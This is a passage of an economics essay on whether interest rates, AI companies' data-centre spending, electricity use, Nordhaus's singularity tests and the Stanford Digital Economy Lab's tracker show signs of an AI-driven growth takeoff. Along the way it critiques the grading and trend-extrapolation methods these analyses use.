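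The effect also looks too large, so its direction is more believable than its size. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that, on the first version's estimates, releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged around 4.25 per cent. The revised version covers 30 releases, which at a tenth of a point each would have lowered yields by about 3 points.

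### Why good news about AI might lower rates

One explanation is that bond buyers may not be the people who gain from AI. Suppose average consumption will grow by 10 per cent a year, but only because shareholders will become very rich, while most bond buyers expect theirs to fall by 1 per cent a year. With δ at 1 per cent and η at 1, those bond buyers would accept an interest rate of about zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe economic models of this kind, and a related one in which AI's gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income and want somewhere safe to put it. They also report Dan Björkegren's finding that yields fall around releases of closed AI models but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

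Government debt provides another explanation. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which draws on work with Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that holders of US government bonds are in effect betting on productivity. Faster growth brings in more tax, which makes the debt safer and lowers the yield that investors require. Wachter and Wachter estimate that if AI raised annual growth by 2 percentage points for 30 years, American debt would end up at about 65 per cent of GDP instead of 120 per cent, and the lower default risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of any rise in interest rates. That is enough to hide a small rise caused by AI, but far less than the rise that a widely expected takeoff would cause.

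Uncertainty lowers rates as well, because people save in case things go badly. A common approximation is

$$r = \delta + \eta\,g - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 v^2$$

where v measures how much growth might vary from year to year. With η at 2 and δ at 1 per cent, certain growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. So does expected growth of 5 per cent if v is 20 points. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains little of the fall in yields around AI releases, but it could still keep the overall level of rates down.

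Fear of disaster can also raise or lower interest rates. Extinction would make saving pointless, but a disaster that most people survived would make it more valuable, because a safe bond would still pay out when its owner was poor. People might also hoard wealth if they thought that whoever was rich when advanced AI arrived would keep control of it. This would not necessarily lower the rate on government bonds. If control came only from owning machines or AI companies, investors would accept a low return on those assets and demand a higher one on everything else.

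Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is "not really one thing", so its effect on interest rates is unclear. The effect could depend, for example, on whether growth brings the new goods Trammell describes. A person who expects only more food has little reason to save, but if she expects treatments that will add decades to her life, she may want to save as much as she can to pay for them. The rule for interest rates assumes that extra money matters less to people as they grow richer, and new goods can slow that decline.

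### What AI companies' spending implies

The companies building data centres have thought a great deal about AI, which may not be true of bond buyers. Wachter and Wachter use these companies' spending to infer how productive the companies must believe AI has become. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The paper puts their spending at $755 billion in 2026, based mostly on company forecasts, and estimates $1,090 billion for 2027.

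The method assumes that companies invest until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its cost. In the model, if AI becomes b times as productive, companies want b times as much AI capital. Depreciation is 25 per cent a year, so investment of $155 billion in 2022 was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies have to replace old equipment, expand the stock to b times its size in the first year, and then maintain the larger stock for the other three. Total investment is therefore

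$$620\,\big[\,0.25 + (b-1) + 3 \times 0.25\,b\,\big]$$

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion the companies have spent or are likely to spend gives a b of about 2.7, so AI has to have become about 2.7 times as productive for the spending to make sense.

The figure is sensitive to the inputs. If investment in 2027 only matched 2026, b would be 2.4. The 2022 spending also includes Amazon's warehouses and other ordinary business. If half of that spending were unrelated to AI and stayed constant, b would be 4.4. More seriously, the calculation measures managers' beliefs, which could be wrong, as they were when telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Companies competing for the same customers may also build more in total than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation assuming each company expects to be the only survivor, and still get values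 of b from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

For the period after 2027, they assume that AI productivity could jump by the same factor again in 2029 and in 2030, with a 50 per cent chance each year:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Data-centre capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 25% | 5% | 8% | 141 GW |
| Transformative | one | 50% | 20% | 19% | 380 GW |
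| Singularity | two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 1,020 GW |

(The paper's introduction gives the last GDP figure as about 40 per cent, but its abstract and results give 58.)

The 25 per cent chance of a singularity follows by multiplication from a probability of 50 per cent a year, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. They did not infer it from the companies' spending. Their singularity is also mild by the standards of growth theory. An extra 58 per cent over seven years is less than 7 per cent a year, well short of explosive growth. But the spending does show that these companies are betting on much more than the 0.7 per cent gain in TFP over ten years that Acemoglu has estimated for AI.

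The paper also helps explain why interest rates might hardly move. Wachter and Wachter give each year after 2030 a 4 per cent chance of another jump, a figure they derive from share prices. Expected growth in the AI sector is then about 7 per cent a year, but most years bring no jump. If investors are fairly cautious, the safe interest rate rises only from 3.6 per cent to between 3.8 and 4.2 per cent, depending on the scenario. The extra return that investors require on shares over bonds rises by up to 3 percentage points. If this is right, beliefs about AI should show up much more clearly in that extra return than in bond yields, although economists cannot observe the extra return directly.

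### Electricity

A takeoff would also need a great deal of power for computers and for the factories and mines that supply them. Energy use has an advantage over GDP as a signal because it does not depend on what people choose to buy. Even if new goods held GDP growth down, the growing number of machines would still need power. Trammell suggests energy as an index of how fast people are using up the universe's resources, though not of how well off they are.

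Wachter and Wachter assume that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $12.5 billion, but cite another estimate as high as $40 billion. The $755 billion planned for 2026 would therefore pay for between 19 and 60 gigawatts. American power stations produce about 500 gigawatts on average. The data centres in the singularity scenario would need twice that if they ran all the time. Some of them would be in other countries, but growth on that scale would be very hard to overlook.

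The Stanford lab reports that growth in US electricity generation has so far risen slightly above its historical average, while growth in total energy use has stayed close to its average. This is roughly what the early years of rapid data-centre growth would look like. If data centres use 5 per cent of a country's electricity, their use grows by 25 per cent a year and all other use stays constant, total electricity use grows by 1.25 per cent in the first year. After ten years, data centres use a third of the total, and total use is growing by about 8 per cent a year. But electric cars, new factories or a hot summer could produce the same small rise, and national generation figures do not separate these uses.

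Improvements in computer efficiency make electricity use a less reliable indicator of growth in computing. If the amount of computing doubles in a year while each computation needs 30 per cent less electricity, electricity use rises by only 40 per cent. Slow growth in electricity use therefore does not mean that computing is growing slowly. Efficiency can also increase total electricity use, because it makes computing cheaper. If halving the electricity per computation leads customers to buy three times as many computations, electricity use rises by half.

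Total energy use is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how a country generates its power. A coal plant loses about two thirds of its fuel's energy as heat, so replacing coal with solar panels can lower total energy use while electricity generation rises. If the chips and robots come from Asian factories, American figures will also exclude much of the energy used to make them.

Electricity generation can also stay flat because supply cannot keep up. New power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and in the meantime data centres compete with other customers for the same electricity. Demand from AI would raise the price of electricity before it raised the amount generated, so the price would be the better signal.

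## Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

Any of these signals can move for reasons unrelated to a takeoff, so it makes sense to look at several together. Nordhaus did this in a 2015 working paper, which he revised in January 2017 and published in a journal in 2021. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now does it every month, using 12 series and a statistical rule for grading them, and has also seen no decisive evidence of a transformation. Both conclusions depend heavily on how one treats slow trends that began long before modern AI.

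### Six tests on American data

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus applied six tests to the US economy. The lab lists the same six from the published article.

| Test | Data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is σ above 1? | Nonfarm business, 1948–2014 | 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
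| Is capital's share of income rising? | Whole economy and nonfarm business, 1948–2015 | Up by close to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is the capital–output ratio rising ever faster? | Private capital adjusted for quality, 1960–2012 | Fell by 0.5% a year to 1990, 1.2% in the 1990s and 0.2% after 2000 | Negative |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Private capital at current prices, 1960–2012 | Software, R&D and similar assets rose from 2.8% to 6.4% | Positive |
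| Do the statistics hide fast productivity growth? | TFP in over 30 industries, 1987–2014 | Very fast only in computers and electronics, at 7.6% a year | Negative |

The first result is ambiguous because it depends on whether technical change was biased. Nordhaus gets a σ of 1.08 if he assumes that technology improved capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias. Between 1948–65 and 1965–2014, the estimate rose from 0.93 to 1.19 without the bias and from 0.48 to 0.83 with it, so substitution may have become easier over time. But the rise in the estimate with bias is within the margin of error, and Oberfield and Raval found no such rise in American factories.

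Nordhaus also estimates an elasticity for information capital alone by comparing how fast its share of the capital stock has risen with how fast its relative price has fallen. The elasticity for information processing equipment is 1.57 over 1929–2015 but 0.71 since 2000. In the later period, the equipment's relative price fell faster than firms increased their use of it.

The fourth and fifth tests show a similar slowdown. The stock of software grew 10.2 per cent a year faster than output in the 1990s, but only 3.2 per cent faster in 2000–12. Information processing equipment rose from 1.8 per cent of private capital in 1960 to 4.5 per cent in 1990, then fell to 3.7 per cent in 2012. The fifth test is positive only because software and R&D kept growing.

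The sixth test addresses a complaint, common in Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. If statisticians underestimated how much airlines' computers had improved, airlines would appear to carry more passengers with the same inputs, and their TFP would rise unusually fast. Nordhaus looked for this pattern across industries and did not find it. Air transport had the second-fastest growth, at 2.7 per cent a year, well behind computers and electronics.

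This leaves the digital goods that consumers buy directly, which made up about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate productivity growth in these goods by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper bound, and calculates that measured aggregate productivity growth would then be 0.025 points too low. This is an arithmetical slip, because 2.5 per cent of 10 points is 0.25 points. An understatement of that size would equal a quarter of measured TFP growth since 2000, but would still be far too small to hide a singularity.

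The 2015 version had seven tests, three of which Nordhaus later dropped or moved out of the list:

- Hourly pay should rise faster and faster. Its growth slowed from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent in 2000–13.
- Capital goods should get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate. The decline slowed from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent a year.
- Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices fall. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, their share tended to fall slightly, which lowered growth by about 0.1 points a year.

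Five of the seven tests were negative, and the two positive ones were the same as in 2017. The verdict therefore did not depend on the exact list of tests, but many of them use overlapping data, so they are hardly independent evidence.

### From a trend to a date

Nordhaus sets the threshold for the singularity at economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. To work out the timing implied by the two positive tests, he uses a simulation to estimate capital's share of income at that threshold. The simulation assumes a fixed workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital whose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year. In the simulation, growth accelerates for decades and passes 20 per cent when capital's share reaches about 80 per cent.

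Capital's share was around 40 per cent in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 points a year. At that rate, it would take about 85 years to rise another 40 points. Nordhaus projects that it will reach that level in 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on which years he uses to fit the trend. (His summary table rounds the wait to 100 years.) He calls such projections "primitive" and uses them only to estimate roughly how far off that level is.

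The threshold of 80 per cent is less secure than it looks. With a fixed workforce, output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \theta\,(g_A + g_K)$$

where θ is capital's share and the bracket is the growth of effective capital. An 80 per cent share goes with 20 per cent growth only if effective capital is growing by 25 per cent a year. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, a share of 40 per cent would be enough, and capital's share was already about that high in 2015.

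Nordhaus extrapolates the growth since 1960 in information capital's share of the capital stock and finds that it would not reach 80 per cent within a century. If we count information processing equipment together with software, R&D and similar assets, the share rose from 4.6 to 10.1 per cent in 52 years. At the same percentage growth rate, it would take nearly 140 more years to reach 80 per cent. But that threshold comes from his simulation, where it refers to capital's share of income, not the share of computers and software in a capital stock that includes houses. An economy could grow explosively while homes, factories and power stations still made up most of its capital by value.

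The projected date also depends heavily on the period used for the trend. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the second quarter of 2026, 47.2 per cent of nonfarm business output did not go to labour. At Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, that share would reach 80 per cent in about 2096, close to his original estimate. At the pace of the past year, when labour's share fell by nearly 2 points, the non-labour share would reach 80 per cent in the mid-2040s. One year is too short to extrapolate from, especially one in which profits jumped, but the method doesn't determine how long the period should be.

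### Slow trends and sudden changes

The main objection to Nordhaus's dates is that a slow trend cannot reveal a sudden change that has not yet begun. In an economy like the earlier example, σ is 2 and capital's share starts at 40 per cent. If AI made effective capital per worker grow by 30 per cent a year, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in under 14 years. An economist who extrapolated the old trend just before that change would predict 85 years. In Trammell and Korinek's economy, where robots exist but cost too much, capital's share does not rise until firms begin to build them, so the test would be negative until the change was under way.

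Nordhaus's model assumes no such break. It keeps σ constant and has technology improve at a steady rate, so its singularity approaches gradually and would be visible decades ahead. The tests are informative about that kind of singularity, but provide little information about one that begins when AI becomes able to do a large group of tasks within a few years.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, where Davidson set his 30 per cent threshold, finds no good reason in economics to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth this century. One reader in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, complains that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a more opinionated model than is usual in long-run forecasting.

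The same reader still gives slow trends some weight. In the very long history of world output, acceleration seems to persist, so after about 40 years of relative stagnation it is natural to expect more stagnation. The reader thinks this might delay a singularity by 20 to 40 years compared with a model that ignores persistence. On these outside economic arguments alone, the reader would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, but still sees a meaningful chance of one soon. Another participant thinks Nordhaus would say less than 10 per cent, though Nordhaus gives no probability and his tests do not imply one.

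A better defence is that Nordhaus meant the tests to be used as a "running scoreboard" of whether growth was heading towards stagnation, acceleration or something in between. In the 2015 version, he calls his conclusion tentative and invites people who worry about the singularity to keep repeating the tests in case the trends change. In the later published article, he claimed that the tests could give "early warning signs". A scoreboard does not require the past trend to continue, so it avoids the main objection. But someone has to keep it up to date and decide in advance how large a change has to be before it counts.

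### Twelve series

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker includes three of Nordhaus's tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. The lab uses one series for each of the first two tests and three for the third. It added the other seven series itself.

| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
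| TFP growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| 10-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share | Strong | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
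| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

The lab dropped σ because it is too hard to measure promptly, and the capital–output ratio because a takeoff could push it either way. It also dropped the test for productivity growth that the national accounts miss, because nobody regularly publishes estimates of it. The lab plans to restore this test using GDP-B, its project to measure benefits that GDP omits.

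Because the tracker uses 12 series, an odd movement in one cannot determine the overall result. The lab describes all 12 as consistent with explosive growth, but not necessarily proof that it is coming.

### Grading the capital share

The lab grades each series as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence. We can see how the method works by applying it to the capital share with illustrative figures.

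A share cannot go below zero or above 100 per cent, which is awkward for a straight-line trend. The lab therefore converts each share into its logit:

$$x = \ln\frac{\text{share}}{1-\text{share}}$$

This can take any value, positive or negative. A share of 40 per cent becomes −0.41, and one of 50 per cent becomes zero. Growth rates need no conversion.

Next, the lab fits a line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997:

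$$x_t = a + b\,t + u_t$$

The term u is the distance from the line at time t. It depends partly on its own recent values, because a share that is above the line in one quarter will usually be above it in the next. Statisticians call this an autoregressive process, and the lab uses the data to choose how many past values to include. Suppose the line passes through 40 per cent in 2010 and x rises by 0.02 a year, which at that level is about half a percentage point.

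One short history is not enough to determine the line exactly, so the lab uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories with different random shocks, and fits a new line to each. In our example, most of the new lines pass close to 40 per cent in 2010.

The lab then uses each new line to simulate what might have happened after 2019. Unusually, it centres the simulated values on the line's level in 2010, as if the trend had stopped that year, instead of letting them continue along the rising line. This gives the range of values one would expect if nothing had changed since 2010 except for ordinary fluctuations.

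Finally, the lab compares the latest one-year average of the real data with one-year averages from the simulations. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, a value from the 80th up to the 95th is mild, and anything from the 95th upwards is strong. If the simulated averages in our example have a standard deviation of 0.03 on the logit scale, about 0.7 percentage points, the grades are:

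| Capital share, one-year average | Grade |
|---|---|
| 39.4% or less | Contradictory |
| Between 39.4% and 40.6% | Neutral |
| From 40.6% to just under 41.2% | Mild |
| 41.2% or more | Strong |

On its old trend, the share would have passed 41.2 per cent by 2013 and reached 44.4 per cent in 2019, so it would have been graded strong years before ChatGPT existed. Even if it had then stopped rising, it would still be graded strong in 2026.

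### Why 2010 matters so much

The lab says it centres the simulations on 2010 so that a series that was falling before 2019 must climb back to a higher level before it counts as evidence, and so that the persistence of a rising trend counts as evidence too.

The first reason is sensible. Suppose a share was falling, with the line passing through 30 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2019. If the simulations continued along the line, they would centre on about 23 per cent in 2026, and a share of 26 per cent could get a strong grade just because it had stopped falling. With the simulations centred on 30 per cent, the share has to rise above its 2010 level to get a strong grade.

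The second reason is harder to accept. In our example, extending the trend line to 2026 would give a capital share of 47.9 per cent. With the same spread as before, the cut-off would be 48.5 per cent for a mild grade and 49.1 per cent for a strong one. A share that had followed its old trend would then be neutral, so whether it counts as strong evidence or none depends entirely on where the lab centres the simulations.

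Both of the tracker's strong grades are of this kind. The lab describes both the capital share and the share of software and R&D in business capital as continuing a "historical upward trend without signs of abatement". In Nordhaus's figures, capital's share of income has been rising since at least 1990, and the share of software, R&D and similar assets since at least 1960. These were also the two tests that came out positive for him, so the tracker repeats his findings under a more emphatic label.

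A trend's persistence has some value as evidence. In the CES model with σ above 1, steady growth in effective capital per worker makes the logit of capital's share rise in a straight line, which is the pattern the lab looks for. But the grade measures how far a series has moved from its 2010 level relative to its usual fluctuations, not how close the economy is to a takeoff. In our example, the capital share would take more than 70 years from 2026 to reach 80 per cent on its old trend, and it would have a strong grade throughout.

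Information processing equipment may deserve more attention than its mild grade suggests. Its share of business equipment fell between 2000 and 2015 and has since recovered, so its grade reflects a real change of direction. But the recovery began well before the current AI boom.

### What chance would produce

Given these percentiles, a stable series has a 20 per cent chance of a mild or strong grade, including a 5 per cent chance of a strong one. Among 12 stable series, we should expect 2.4 mild or strong grades, of which 0.6 would be strong.

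| Grade | Expected by chance | June reading | 1 July reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

Six of the 12 series have mild or strong grades. If the series were stable and independent, the chance of six or more such grades would be about 2 per cent. But two of the six come from old trends, which are not stable in this sense. Among the other ten series, four have mild or strong grades, where we would expect two by chance. Four or more would occur about 12 per cent of the time even if all ten were independent.

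The indicators are far from independent. A boom in output tends to raise all three growth series. Electricity generation accounts for much of total energy use. Software appears in two of the series for information capital. Suppose the country has software worth 40, R&D worth 60 and other business capital worth 300. If the value of software rises to 50 and nothing else changes, software's share of software and R&D rises from 40 to 45 per cent, and the combined share of software and R&D in business capital also rises, from 25 to 27 per cent.

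Such overlaps leave the expected number of high grades at 2.4 but make extreme totals more common. If the 12 series came in four groups of three that always moved together, six or more high grades would occur 18 per cent of the time. Three of the six current high grades are for information capital. The three growth series and the two network-adjusted capital shares are neutral.

The short sample may also make the grading rule give too many extreme grades. Estimates of how long fluctuations last tend to be too low when they use only about 20 years of data, because a long swing can look like part of the trend. The simulated values then stay too close to their centre, and so do the cut-offs. If 70 per cent of x's distance from the trend line persists from one year to the next, and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.02, then x has a standard deviation of 0.028. If the true figure is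 90 per cent, the standard deviation is 0.046, and the correct cut-offs are more than 1.5 times as far from the centre. Refitting the line to simulated histories allows for uncertainty about the trend, but does not remove this bias.

### One new grade and a new definition

The lab's first research note reports seven neutral, three mild and two strong grades as of May 2026. By 1 July the real interest rate had moved from neutral to mild, making the counts six, four and two. The lab's comment on interest rates was the same both times, and a series near the 80th percentile can change grade after a very small movement, so this single change is weak evidence of a trend.

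Interest rates were also one of the few indicators that could easily have moved, because bond prices are available every day. Government agencies publish some of the other data, such as the value of the software stock, only once a year, and may later revise them. The tracker's monthly updates can therefore contain less new information than they appear to.

When the lab renamed the tracker between the two readings, it also redefined what it was looking for. The June page described explosive growth driven by AI, in which production relies mainly on capital and less and less on labour. The July page describes an economic change at least as important as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. Growth that no longer depends on labour is now "a key example" rather than the definition. The August edition of the research note uses the new name but keeps a narrow definition based on capital-driven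 growth.

The 12 indicators stayed the same, although they fit the narrow definition better. If AI helped scientists make discoveries ten times as fast, but firms still needed workers to apply them, the effect could be as important as the Industrial Revolution. TFP growth would show it, but the capital share and the network-adjusted shares might not rise. According to the July page, capital is also expected to account for a growing share of research costs. That would be an early sign of the feedback between AI and research, but none of the 12 indicators measures capital's share of research costs.

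### Warning or confirmation

Nordhaus hoped for early warnings, but the lab chose "direct measures of economic impact" over more speculative indicators that might move earlier. It reasons that a real transformation must eventually appear in these measures. The main exception is the real interest rate, which also reflects investors' expectations.

A sudden takeoff, at least, would not take decades to register. If one-year output growth normally averages 2.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the cut-offs for mild and strong evidence are about 3.6 and 4.8 per cent. If growth jumped to an annual rate of 30 per cent for one quarter, the one-year average would rise to about 9 per cent, and the series would be graded strong as soon as the figures appeared. A rapid recovery from a deep recession could also push growth past 4.8 per cent, but the grade would lapse as the recovery dropped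 out of the one-year average.

All of this applies only to the United States. If factories in Asia were the first to build robots with almost no human labour, the American capital share for electronics might not change, because the machines would arrive as imports. American statistics would record cheaper equipment and perhaps a rise in investment. The first evidence of machines making machines would be in another country's accounts.
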